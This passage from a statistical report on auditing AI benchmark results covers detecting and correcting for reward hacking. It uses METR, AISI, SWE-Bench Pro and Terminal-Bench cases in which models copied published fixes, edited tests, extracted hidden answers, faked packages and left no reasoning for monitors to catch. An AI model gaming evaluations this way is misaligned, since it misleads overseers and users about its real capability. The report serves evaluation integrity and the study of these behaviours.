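When use is rare, the estimate depends heavily on specificity. If 4% of runs are flagged, the estimated prevalence is 3.8% at 99% specificity, 1.3% at 97%, and zero at 96%. A lower specificity gives a negative estimate, which means that either the assumed error rates are wrong for these runs or chance has distorted the flagged share. Sensitivity matters less here, since cutting it from 80% to 60% raises the estimate only from 2.6% to 3.4%.

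The error rates are themselves estimates, from runs whose true status the auditor knows. Edwards and colleagues give the variance of the corrected figure. With f for the flagged share, s for sensitivity, c for specificity and ρ for the estimated prevalence, it is

variance = [f(1 − f)/n + s(1 − s)ρ²/m + c(1 − c)(1 − ρ)²/r] / (s + c − 1)²

n is the number of runs in the audit, m is the number of known exploits used to measure sensitivity, and r is the number of known clean runs used to measure specificity. When ρ is small, the sensitivity term almost disappears, so extra clean runs improve the estimate far more than extra exploits do. In the example with 1,000 runs, calibrating on 100 exploits and 100 clean runs gives an estimate of 2.6% with a standard error of 1.9 percentage points. Using 1,000 clean runs instead reduces the standard error to about 1.0 point.

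In a medical example from Edwards and colleagues, a rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%. The correction lowered this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 points, mostly because the specificity estimate came from only 32 people without HIV. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when the detector is weak, because the denominator approaches zero.

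For rare exploits, checking every flag by hand is often better. If the human verdicts are right, no false alarms remain, and dividing the confirmed share by the sensitivity gives the prevalence. In the example, people would confirm about 20 of the 40 flags, and 2.05% divided by 0.8 is again 2.6%. The confirmed share alone is a lower bound on the prevalence.

#### When the detector treats entrants differently

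A ranking depends on differences between entrants, so a detector whose accuracy varies between entrants can distort it more than one that is equally inaccurate for all of them. Suppose A and B each use a loophole in 5% of runs, and the detector catches 80% of A's exploits but only 40% of B's. If it also wrongly flags 2% of each entrant's clean runs, it flags 5.9% of A's runs and 3.9% of B's. An auditor who assumes an 80% catch rate when correcting both figures gets 5.0% for A and 2.4% for B, and may wrongly conclude that A exploits the loophole about twice as often.

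*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that reusing one calibration for several models assumes the judge's error rates are the same for all of them. Edwards and colleagues recommend separate error rates for each group unless there is good reason to think they are equal.

A detector that depends on written reasoning would probably miss more of Claude Opus 4.7's exploits than of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that Opus 4.7 left no written reasoning for 87% of the actions that AISI classed as cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol usually wrote some, but in 40% of cases it gave no sign of an unauthorised action. Asking the models afterwards would also be unreliable, because AISI found that they didn't consistently admit to what they had done.

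### Calibrating a detector on known exploits

Measuring a scanner's sensitivity requires runs known to contain an exploit, and ordinary runs supply few. Mohl and colleagues found so few clear violations that they altered tasks and prompts to create more. They used these artificial cases only to develop their scanners, then tested the finished scanners against human verdicts on unaltered benchmarks. The scanners' performance varied substantially between benchmarks, types of flaw and models, so an error rate measured on one benchmark may not apply to another. The human graders could see the scanners' output during this test, which helped them confirm flaws they would have struggled to find alone but may also have made them less likely to notice flaws the scanners had missed.

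Other researchers build tests in which software can recognise an exploit without human judgement. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted loopholes, such as a file containing the answer, in text-based games and had software record whenever a model used one. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) did the same for the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. They added a folder of solutions and tests, with a notice explaining its purpose, and recorded every time an agent opened one of the files. The software detects only the use of planted loopholes, so it may miss other kinds of cheating.

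*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes programming problems from existing benchmarks and changes the tests so that they contradict the written instructions. A model can then pass only by violating the instructions, so nearly every pass is a known exploit. For the tasks based on SWE-bench, the researchers checked that neither the original correct solution nor an empty one would pass the changed tests.

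The detectors' sensitivity varied widely in those passes. AI monitors caught 86% to 89% of the exploits on short, single-file problems. On the larger tasks from SWE-bench, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. Some of the missed agents had given a plausible excuse, such as keeping the software compatible with older versions, and the monitor accepted it. If a detector with 98% specificity flags 4% of runs, the estimated prevalence is 2.3% at 89% sensitivity and 5.0% at 42% sensitivity.

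Specificity was harder to measure. The researchers ran the same monitors on passing runs from the original, solvable tasks. When they read some of the flagged runs, most contained real exploits, so the flag rate on solvable tasks is only an upper limit on the false-alarm rate. An auditor who wants known clean runs has to confirm them by hand or produce them in an environment where the exploit is impossible.

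Planted loopholes may also make a detector look better than it is. An agent that opens a folder of solutions leaves an obvious trace, but one that slightly adjusts its code to fit the tests may not. Ideally, the known exploits should resemble the ones entrants use on the benchmark being audited.

#### Why propensity is not prevalence

These tests also measure how often models exploit a loophole that the researchers planted. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of *ImpossibleBench* tasks based on SWE-bench. Those tasks are unsolvable, so a model can pass them only by exploiting their tests, whereas it can solve many tasks on a normal benchmark honestly. Both studies of planted loopholes found that models generally exploited them more on harder tasks, so the rate on a real leaderboard depends on its mix of tasks as well as on how easy its loopholes are to find.

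Instructions matter just as much. On one set of short unsolvable problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loose prompt and 1% with a strict one that told it to stop and report faulty tests. Scores on the original problems did not differ statistically significantly between the prompts. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, the five models opened the planted files in 23% to 48% of runs without a warning. A general request to avoid unintended solutions lowered the rate for four models but raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 48% to 60%. Explicitly forbidding them to read the folder cut the rate to zero for three models, but Gemini still opened the files in 16% of runs.

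Different tests of propensity give different results. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni ran four of their models on two other tests, and the models exploited 78% to 100% of the tasks in *ImpossibleBench* but at most 2% of those in EvilGenie, another test of reward hacking in programming. GLM-5.2 exploited the planted files most often of the four, yet had the lowest rate on *ImpossibleBench*. A single propensity score therefore can't predict which entrants on a leaderboard have inflated their results.

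Opening a planted file also doesn't prove that an agent gained anything from it. Roth, Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may open one out of curiosity.

### What audits of ordinary runs have found

The published counts differ in what they measure as well as in size.

| Audit | Runs | What it counted | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamin and Edelman, Cybench | 40 tasks, with different numbers of runs per model | Successes that used answers found online | 0.3% |
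| Hamin and Edelman, SWE-bench Verified | 498 tasks, one run per model | Successes that used a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| Same runs | Same | Successes that satisfied the tests without a real fix | 0.2% |
| Hamin and Edelman, internal CVE-Bench | 15 tasks, with different numbers of runs per model | Successes that bypassed the intended vulnerability | 4.8% |
| AISI, cyber tests | 475 for each of five models | Attempts, successful or not | 7.8% to 14.1%, depending on the model |
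| Cole and colleagues, OWE-Bench | 2,912 across 14 models | Attempts, successful or not | 1.3% |
| Same runs | Same | Attempts with a score above zero | 0.3% |

CAISI searched records it had collected for other purposes. Its staff confirmed each successful exploit by hand, but the detector may have missed others, so the percentages are lower bounds. The percentages also pool several models, which hides the differences between models that matter for a ranking. On SWE-bench Verified, all five passes that satisfied the tests without a real fix came from o4-mini, and both passes that used later code came from o3. The exploits CAISI found could therefore have added at most 1.0 point to o4-mini's score and 0.4 to o3's. They added nothing to the scores of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 or DeepSeek's R1-0528. A point is well within the noise of a single run of a 500-task benchmark, but it could still change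 the order of two models with close scores.

On Cybench, GPT-5 accounted for three of the four successful exploits and o3 for the other. On CVE-Bench, five models bypassed the intended vulnerability, often on the same tasks. Because this inflated several models' scores, the higher rate on CVE-Bench doesn't necessarily mean its ranking is more distorted.

Failed attempts were much more common. Every model that CAISI examined for guessing on Cybench tried to guess the secret string on at least one task, and some did so in most of their runs, but no guess succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, all five models edited test files at least once, and o4-mini did so most often, at eight times. These edits didn't raise their scores, because the benchmark restores the test files before grading. An auditor who counted these attempts as successes would greatly overstate the inflation.

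AISI's rates also count attempts. The Decoder reports 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives 475 runs for each model. With that many runs, the 95% margin of error is about three points for the highest rates, so the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real, but the order of the three GPT models could be due to chance. AISI found no clear link between capability and the rate of attempts.

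AISI calls its rates lower bounds because its AI monitor may have missed some attempts. That holds only if false alarms are rare, which AISI tried to ensure by revising the monitor several times. If the monitor had flagged 2% of clean runs, nearly two percentage points of each rate would be false alarms. The rates also can't go directly into the score formula, because they count attempts rather than successes. AISI reviews the runs behind its published capability results by hand and says that, to the best of its knowledge, those results contain no successful cheating. An entrant could therefore attempt an exploit in one run in seven without inflating its score.

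CAISI and AISI tested different models on different tasks, and AISI counted failed attempts, so the difference between CAISI's 0.3% and AISI's 14.1% does not show that cheating has increased.

The OWE-Bench audit is the most complete of the three. AI reviewers read all 2,912 runs, and people checked every finding included in the count. The rate still depends on what counts as an attempt. Ten of the 38 attempts involved reusing public example designs in a computer-aided design task, which Cole and colleagues consider the least clear-cut kind. Without those ten, the overall rate falls from 1.3% to 1.0%, and the model with the most attempts is Beam 1.0 instead of Gemini 4 Argon. Cole and colleagues also left out eleven borderline cases, but published them with the audit data so others could apply a different rule.

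The audit found no attempts to exploit the loophole in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's 208 runs. Even if it caught 80% of exploits, a true rate of up to about 1.8% would be compatible with that result at the 95% confidence level.

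## Re-scoring recorded runs in which the loophole was used

After an audit has flagged the runs that used a loophole, someone has to decide how to score them. Retesting the entrant with the loophole closed would give the best answer, but the model may no longer be available, or the runs may be too expensive to repeat. The alternative is re-scoring, which changes the marks of recorded runs without repeating them.

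An auditor can count a flagged run as a failure, keep it as a success, drop it, or replace it with the result of a comparable clean run. Each choice amounts to a guess about how many of the flagged runs the entrant would have passed honestly. Call that share q. If c is the share of all runs that are clean passes and f is the share that are flagged, then

score without the loophole = c + q × f

| Treatment of flagged runs | Resulting score | Assumed q | Direction of bias |
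|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | c | 0 | Too low, if the entrant could have solved any of them |
| Keep as successes | c + f | 1 | Too high, unless it could have solved them all |
| Drop | c / (1 − f) | The pass rate on unflagged runs | Too high, if exploits cluster on hard tasks |
| Replace | c + r × f | r, the pass rate of the comparable clean runs | Depends on how comparable they are |

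An entrant with 60 clean passes, 20 clean failures and 20 flagged runs scores 60% if the auditor counts the flagged runs as failures, 80% if the auditor counts them as successes and 75% if the auditor drops them. Dropping them still involves a guess, because 75% is the right score only if the entrant would have passed 15 of the 20 flagged runs without the loophole. If it would have passed five, the right score is 65%.

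Counting flagged runs as failures is a sensible rule for a competition because it removes the reward for cheating, but it is a harsh estimate of ability. An agent may copy an answer because copying is quicker, even when it could solve the task itself. After Dan and colleagues blocked GitHub, agents still passed about two-thirds of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks they had previously passed by copying.

### How far the bounds can be trusted

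Because q is between 0 and 1, counting all flagged runs as failures gives a lower bound on the true score, and counting them all as successes gives an upper bound. The auditor doesn't need to know why the entrant used the loophole, but the flags must be correct for these bounds to hold.

If the detector flags a clean pass by mistake, the bottom bound drops and the range becomes wider than necessary, but the true score still lies inside it. A missed exploit stays among the clean passes and can push the bottom bound above the true score. If the detector in the example catches only 80% of exploits, the 20 flagged runs imply that it missed about five more. If all five passed, the bottom bound should be 55%, not 60%.

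An agent that spends its time on an exploit that doesn't work may fail a task it would otherwise have solved. A strict upper bound therefore counts every flagged run as a pass, including those that originally failed. An auditor who is confident that the failed exploits didn't cause those failures can leave those runs as failures and get a narrower range.

The bounds differ by f, the share of runs flagged, so the choice of treatment matters little when few runs use the loophole. Cole and colleagues found attempts in 1.3% of OWE-Bench runs, so the strict bounds are about 1.3 points apart for the average model.

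### From score bounds to places

The bounds also limit where an entrant can finish. Its best possible place assumes that it deserved all its flagged passes and its rivals deserved none of theirs, and its worst possible place assumes the reverse:

best place = 1 + number of rivals whose lower bound is above its upper bound

worst place = 1 + number of rivals whose upper bound is above its lower bound

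| Entrant | Flagged runs as failures | Flagged runs as successes | Best place | Worst place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 78 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 70 | 72 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 66 | 67 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 55 | 64 | 3 | 4 |

A could rank anywhere from first to fourth, but the order of the other three is certain, because B's lower bound is above C's upper bound and C's lower bound is above D's upper bound. The loophole therefore doesn't matter to someone choosing between B and C.

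Ranking everyone once under the failure rule and once under the success rule can miss some possible rankings. A comes third under the failure rule and first under the success rule. It comes fourth only if it would have failed its flagged runs while D would have passed nearly all of its own. This may be unlikely, but we can't rule it out from the flags alone.

These ranks also don't account for chance variation. To include it, an auditor can calculate both bounds on each draw of a paired bootstrap, then report a range from the low end of the failure interval to the high end of the success interval.

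### Why dropping runs is not neutral

Dropping flagged runs works well if those runs are a random sample of all runs, but they rarely are. In both studies of planted loopholes described earlier, models generally exploited the loopholes more on harder tasks, so dropping the flagged runs leaves an easier test.

Suppose an agent attempts 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones, once each. Without the loophole, it would solve 45 of the easy tasks and 15 of the hard ones, for a score of 60%. Instead, it uses the loophole on 30 of the hard tasks. How much this distorts its score depends on how many of those 30 it would have solved anyway.

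| Treatment | Exploits 30 hard tasks at random | Exploits only hard tasks it can't solve |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 51% | 60% |
| Drop | 73% | 86% |
| Drop, then weight easy and hard tasks equally | 60% | 83% |
| Keep as successes | 81% | 90% |
| True score | 60% | 60% |

If the agent uses the loophole on hard tasks chosen at random, its pass rate on the remaining hard runs is still its true rate of 30%. Giving easy and hard tasks their original weights then produces the correct score. If the agent uses the loophole only when it is stuck, the remaining hard runs are mostly successes, and reweighting barely helps. In that case, counting the loophole runs as failures gives exactly the right score. The pass marks alone aren't enough to tell the two cases apart, but the run records may show whether the agent tried to solve the task before it looked for a shortcut.

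Dropping runs also makes a ranking less fair because entrants are then scored on different tasks. If an agent cheats on the hardest tasks, they no longer count toward its average, while an honest rival's failures on them still do. The auditor could restore a common test by removing those tasks for every entrant, but they may be the ones that best separate the leaders.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11 hours, 71 hours or 270

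In June 2026, one model's result changed by a factor of more than 20 depending on how flagged runs were treated. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks before its release. METR counted it as cheating when the model improved its performance by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallowed. It detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

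METR reports its results as a *time horizon*, which measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can manage by how long they take people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals first attempt most of the tasks to establish those times. The AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which that chance is one half, not the time the agent itself spends working.

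The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The fit estimates h and β together from the passes and failures, as the forum post *How to game the METR plot* describes.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR obtained these estimates:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
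|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Keep as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is nearly seven working weeks, although the tasks take people at most about a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

#### Why the estimates are so far apart

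Suppose, for example, that a model passes 90% of two-hour tasks without cheating. On 16-hour tasks, 20% of its runs are clean passes, 20% are clean failures and 60% are flagged. Its pass rate on the 16-hour tasks is 20% if flagged runs count as failures, 50% if they are dropped and 80% if they count as successes. A curve through the two-hour and 16-hour pass rates crosses 50% at about 7 hours if flagged runs count as failures and at 16 hours if they are dropped.

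Under the third, the curve crosses 50% at about 560 hours, because the pass rate falls only from 90% to 80% between two hours and 16. No task in the example is close to 560 hours long, so the figure depends entirely on the assumption that success keeps declining at the same gentle rate.

METR's measurements on real tasks are open to the same problem. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR used a suite of 228 tasks that it introduced in January (METR, 2026). Only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more, and these largely determine a strong model's horizon. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite, so neither 71 hours nor 270 hours is a reliable measurement.

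Dropping the runs left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, so the interval for that treatment extends to 11,400 hours, almost 900 times its lower end. METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, ran from 75 to 350 minutes, a ratio of less than five.

Other known weaknesses of the measure are small by comparison. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting GPT-5.6 Sol's flagged runs as successes instead of failures changed its horizon by a factor of at least 24.

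A 24-fold difference in hours doesn't mean a 24-fold difference in ability, however. In the invented example, raising the pass rate on long tasks from 20% to 80% multiplied the horizon by almost 80. Equal multiples of the horizon also aren't equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data with a more flexible curve and found that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

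The bounds are also less secure for a horizon than for a pass rate, because extra passes on short tasks can lower the horizon estimate. In the 560-hour case, raising the pass rate on two-hour tasks from 90% to 95% would make the curve steeper and lower the horizon to about 100 hours. An auditor who wants bounds on a horizon should first bound the pass rates, then try different combinations of those rates across short and long tasks.

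#### What it did to the model's rank

With its cheating runs counted as failures, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer. At over 270 hours, it would have been far ahead of both.

GPT-5.4, an earlier model, shows a similar but smaller reversal, though the evidence is weak. gentic.news relays figures from an unnamed observer that give it a horizon of about 5.7 hours if exploits count as failures, which is the standard rule, and 13 hours if they count as successes. Claude Opus 4.6 had roughly 12 hours under the standard rule. Counting exploits as successes would therefore put GPT-5.4 about an hour ahead, but only if Claude Opus 4.6 were still scored under the standard rule. That lead would mean little anyway, because METR (2026) puts the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, though somewhat less for comparisons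 between models.

#### What METR concluded instead

METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

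This evidence can support a broad judgement but can't establish the model's place in a ranking. The trend shows what to expect of a typical new model, so it can't show whether this one was unusual. The benchmark scores came from the developer, and their reliability depends on how well exploits were handled on those benchmarks. OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

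METR's standard rule of counting cheating as failure can make a model look less capable than it is, which is the error a developer worried about dangerous abilities would most want to avoid. When a safety decision depends on a capability threshold, it is more cautious to check whether the upper bound crosses it. GPT-5.6 Sol's upper bound was too unreliable for this check, so METR had to rely on outside evidence.

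METR's published procedure still relies on re-scoring. AI models, keyword searches and people flag possible exploits, and several human reviewers then check the flagged runs and decide their scores. METR publishes a time horizon only when it has an estimate it is confident in. In September 2026, its most recent addition, from May, was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and GPT-5.6 Sol had no entry.

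In November, METR published a new round of measurements in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this round added more open-ended tasks and others that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Longer tasks reduce the need to extend the curve beyond the data, but METR must still decide how to score a flagged run. If models cheat more on hard tasks, many runs on the new tasks may be flagged.

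### ForgeCode: replacing runs with clean ones

Replacement estimates q instead of assuming it. The closest substitutes for flagged runs are the same entrant's clean runs of the same task. If an agent attempts a task six times, and three of its four clean runs pass, the auditor can give each of the two flagged runs a score of 0.75. This keeps every task at its original weight, but it overstates ability if the agent cheats mainly when an attempt is going badly. It also can't be used when every run of a task is flagged.

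An audit of Terminal-Bench 2 re-scored ForgeCode, a coding harness, less directly, by replacing the affected runs with the same model's results in a clean harness. ForgeCode's score fell from 81.8% to about 71.7%, and it dropped from first to fourteenth on the leaderboard.

The fall of 10.1 points is equivalent to nine of the benchmark's 89 tasks, but it doesn't show how many runs were affected. If the model passed none of the affected tasks in the clean harness, about 10% of ForgeCode's runs were undeserved passes. If it passed half of them, about 20% of runs were affected, and counting those runs as failures would have given a score near 62%. In either case, 71.7% is an estimate between the bounds, and counting the affected runs as failures could only have given the same score or a lower one.

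The main assumption is that ForgeCode without the loophole would have done as well on those tasks as the clean harness did. Buchanan and colleagues' 20-point swing for GPT-5.4 between two harnesses shows how wrong that could be. The resulting error is

error in score = affected share × difference in pass rate between the harnesses

With 20% of runs affected and a 20-point difference, the estimate would be wrong by four points. ForgeCode's true score would be nearly 76% if it is the better harness and about 68% if it is the worse one. The replacement runs must also be free of exploits, or the corrected score will still be inflated.

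ForgeCode's rank of fourteenth is less certain than its score. Thirteen entries lie within the 10.1 points it lost, so the average gap between neighbouring entries is about 0.8 points. A single task is worth 1.1 points, which is more than that gap, and an error of four points could move ForgeCode by around five places. It would be safer to say that ForgeCode dropped out of the leading group, though even that assumes the entries now above it earned their scores.

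Accounts of ForgeCode's original rank also differ. Wang and colleagues place ForgeCode with GPT-5.4 third on Terminal-Bench 2, not first. Both ranks could be correct, because leaderboards change as new entries arrive and one harness can appear with several models. A fall to fourteenth is thirteen places from first but eleven from third, so a report of a corrected rank should include the leaderboard's date and the exact pairing of harness and model.

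## Running the test again with the loophole closed

Re-scoring requires guessing how many flagged runs an entrant would have passed without the loophole. Running the test again with the loophole closed measures that number. This requires a second set of runs, and the result is accurate only to the extent that the fix removes the loophole and changes nothing else.

### The paired design

In a paired re-run, each entrant attempts the same tasks with the loophole open and with it closed. The model version, prompt, harness, machines and budgets stay the same. Both sets of runs should happen at about the same time, because a company can update a hosted model without renaming it.

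The time limit should stay the same even though copying is usually faster than solving. An agent that has to do the work itself may run out of time on a task it could finish with another hour. With equal limits, that failure counts as part of the loophole's effect, which is right if speed is part of the test. When Dan and colleagues gave every run on SWE-Bench Pro V2 50 minutes, for example, 78 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's 642 runs reached the limit, though 65 of those still passed.

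With one run per task in each condition, the tasks fall into four groups:

| | Passes with loophole closed | Fails with loophole closed |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes with loophole open** | No change | b tasks |
| **Fails with loophole open** | c tasks | No change |

On a benchmark of n tasks, the loss in score is

loss = (b − c) / n

Counting only the lost passes, b, would exaggerate the effect of closing the loophole, because some results change by chance in both directions. If an agent passes a task with probability p, it has a p(1 − p) chance of passing the first time and failing the second, and the same chance of the reverse. Repeating the test without closing the loophole should therefore produce about as many gains as losses.

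McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, checks whether b and c differ by more than chance would explain. It ignores the unchanged tasks and treats each changed one as a coin toss. When there are plenty of changed tasks, the calculation is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and a value beyond about 2 in either direction is unlikely to be luck. The standard error of the loss is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

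Dan and colleagues used an exact version of this test to compare harnesses on 642 tasks. GLM-5.3 solved 15 tasks only in the first of two harnesses and 21 only in the second. Chance alone would often split these 36 tasks at least as unevenly (p = 0.41). Another model, Inkling, solved 64 tasks only in one harness and 27 only in another, a difference of 5.8 points (95% interval 2.9 to 8.6, z = 3.9).

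A single run in each condition can miss a small effect. In *WatchPoint*, about 12% of tasks changed between pass and fail when the same model tried them again. At that rate, about 84 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks would change by chance, and the loss would have a standard error of about 1.3 points. Repeated runs reduce this error. The auditor then uses a paired bootstrap to compare the entrant's pass rate on each task in the two conditions, because McNemar's test would wrongly treat several runs of one task as separate tasks.

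To study a ranking, the auditor measures how much score each entrant loses when the loophole is closed, then subtracts one entrant's loss from another's. This difference, the differential inflation, has a standard error about 1.4 times that of a single loss. A re-run that measures each entrant's inflation fairly well may therefore still be too small to show which of two neighbouring entrants should rank higher.

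### Flagged passes and lost passes

The most useful comparison is between the passes that a reviewer flagged and the passes that the entrant loses when the loophole closes. If an entrant has F flagged passes and a net loss of L, then

share of flagged passes kept = 1 − L / F

This is the q that re-scoring has to guess, provided that the flags are complete and the closure affects nothing else.

When Dan and colleagues blocked GitHub in the SWE-Bench Pro case described earlier, the model lost 114 of its 351 copied passes and kept the other 68%.

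Those figures cover only tasks the model had already passed, so they can't include any gains to set against the losses. In SWE-Bench Pro Verified, another team's revision of the same benchmark, Dan and colleagues report both. With the leaks blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes, a difference far larger than chance would explain (McNemar's z = 12). The 15 gains suggest that chance also caused about 15 of the losses, which leaves a net loss of 171 tasks, or 23 percentage points if the model attempted all 731. If chance caused a similar number of losses in the first case, the loss there would fall from 114 tasks to about 100.

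Jain did both an audit and a re-run for Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding tool and makes its own coding model, Composer 2.5. An AI auditor read all 731 SWE-Bench Pro runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at Opus's maximum reasoning setting, without knowing which runs had passed. Opus had found the published fix on the web in 57% of the runs and in the repository's change history, which comes with the code, in 9%.

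Of the model's successes, 63% were flagged as retrieved fixes. Counting all of these as failures would lower its score by about 55 points, from 87.1% to about 32%. When Cursor removed the history and restricted internet access, the score fell by 14 points, to 73.0%. Composer 2.5 lost more, falling from 74.7% to 54.0%.

#### IQuest-Coder

For IQuest-Coder-V1, an open coding model, the share of flagged runs was also much larger than the drop in score. Its developer first reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. According to *Hodoscope* (2026), which introduces a tool for finding unusual behaviour in run records, the developer had used outdated test environments whose repository history contained the later fixes. The model had searched that history for the answer in 24.4% of runs. The corrected score is 76.2%, a drop of 5.2 percentage points.

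aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, a secondary source, attributes the new figure to a re-run in the official environment. The arithmetic supports this. On 500 tasks with one run each, 24.4% is 122 flagged runs, and an original score of 81.4% leaves 93 failures. Even if every one of those failures had been a flagged run, at least 29 flagged runs must have passed. Marking them as failures would have lowered the score to 75.6% or less. The published 76.2% is too high for that method.

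The correction was large enough to change how the model compared with its rivals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 lists six models on SWE-bench Verified, with scores from 76.2% to 80.9%. At 81.4%, IQuest-Coder would have been ahead of all of them. At 76.2%, it ties with the lowest, Gemini 3 Pro. (Developers use different harnesses, so the exact order means little.)

*Hodoscope* also shows how much a rate of use depends on what the auditor counts. It compared IQuest-Coder's actions with those of four other models, and the group of history searches it found made up only 2.0% of all actions.

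#### When the loss is larger than the flags

The loss can also exceed the share of flagged instances. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, ran models five times on every SWE-Bench Pro task, with and without the future history in the test environment. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell 6.9 points, from 57.45% to 50.58%, although it had opened the fix in only 4.7% of instances.

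The loss has a standard error of at most about 1.2 points, so chance can't explain all of it. Chance could explain some of the 2.2 points by which the loss exceeds the share of flagged runs. The model may also have used the history in ways the flags didn't cover, or the history may have helped it legitimately. Counting the flagged runs as failures would have removed at most 4.7 points, so the lower bound from re-scoring would have been higher than the re-run score.

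| Study | Model | Flagged, % of tasks | Net loss, points | Share of flagged passes kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan and colleagues | Unnamed frontier model | 48.0 | 15.6 | 68% |
| Jain | Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 54.9 | 14.1 | 74% |
| Developer's correction | IQuest-Coder-V1 | 24.4 | 5.2 | Up to 79% |
| Gupta and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.7 | 6.9 | Loss exceeds flags |

The first two rows count only flagged passes, while the others may include flagged runs that failed. In the first three cases, treating every flag as a failure would have badly overstated the inflation. The last row shows why it would be unsafe to apply a standard discount, such as assuming that an entrant keeps 70% of its flagged passes.

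When Gupta and colleagues prompted models to look in the history, the gain rose to between 17 and 21 points. That is close to the loophole's exploitability and several times the inflation in ordinary runs, where removing the history lowered GPT-5.4's score by 3.3 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 3.7.

These three models stayed in the same order, but GPT-5.4's lead over Opus 4.6 grew from 2.5 points to 6.0, and Opus 4.6's lead over Sonnet 4.6 shrank from 3.8 points to 0.6.

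### What else changes when a loophole closes

Closing a loophole can also make honest work harder, and then the drop in score overstates how much the loophole inflated it. Blocking a website is the usual example. Adams, Patankar and Martin of the AI developer Poolside describe in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* how the company tried to block GitHub. But the software that set up and graded the tasks needed the site to download packages, and agents had good reasons to read other projects' code there. Some benchmarks can't run offline because their tasks involve downloading something.

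Developers sometimes accept this drawback. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) reports an evaluation in which agents could not fetch web pages, even though some task descriptions linked to pages or images that the agents might have needed. The developers judged the risk of leaked answers to be worse.

One way to detect such side effects is to compare scores before and after the closure on tasks where the detector found no exploits. Those scores should stay about the same. If they fall by, say, three points, either the closure has removed something useful or the detector has missed exploits, and reading some of the newly failed runs should show which.

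The re-run can instead understate the inflation if an entrant switches to another loophole and its score stays high. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes web search and repository history as two routes to the same answer, so closing only one is not enough. At Poolside, a model in training jumped by 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend, to about 64%, which would have put it first on the leaderboard. The model was getting solutions from the repository history. After Adams and colleagues removed the history, they found agents getting solutions from GitHub. Once GitHub was blocked, agents turned to web archives and package registries.

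Runs with the loophole closed need the same audit as the open runs, because closing a loophole can produce new exploits. When Dan and colleagues cut off network access, some agents that could not download a software package made a fake version of it. The fakes passed in the environment where the agent had worked, but failed when Dan and colleagues copied only the agent's submitted changes into a clean environment and graded them there. There were few such cases (Gemini 3.8 Flash did it on three tasks), but without the second grading each would have counted as an honest pass.

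#### Several repairs at once

If an operator makes several changes before the re-run, the difference in scores reflects all of them. Comparing the original SWE-Bench Pro with V2 would be a poor way to measure copying, because the revision also repaired or removed 480 faulty tasks. Repairing faulty tasks tends to raise scores while blocking access lowers them, so the overall change could be small even if copying had inflated scores a lot.

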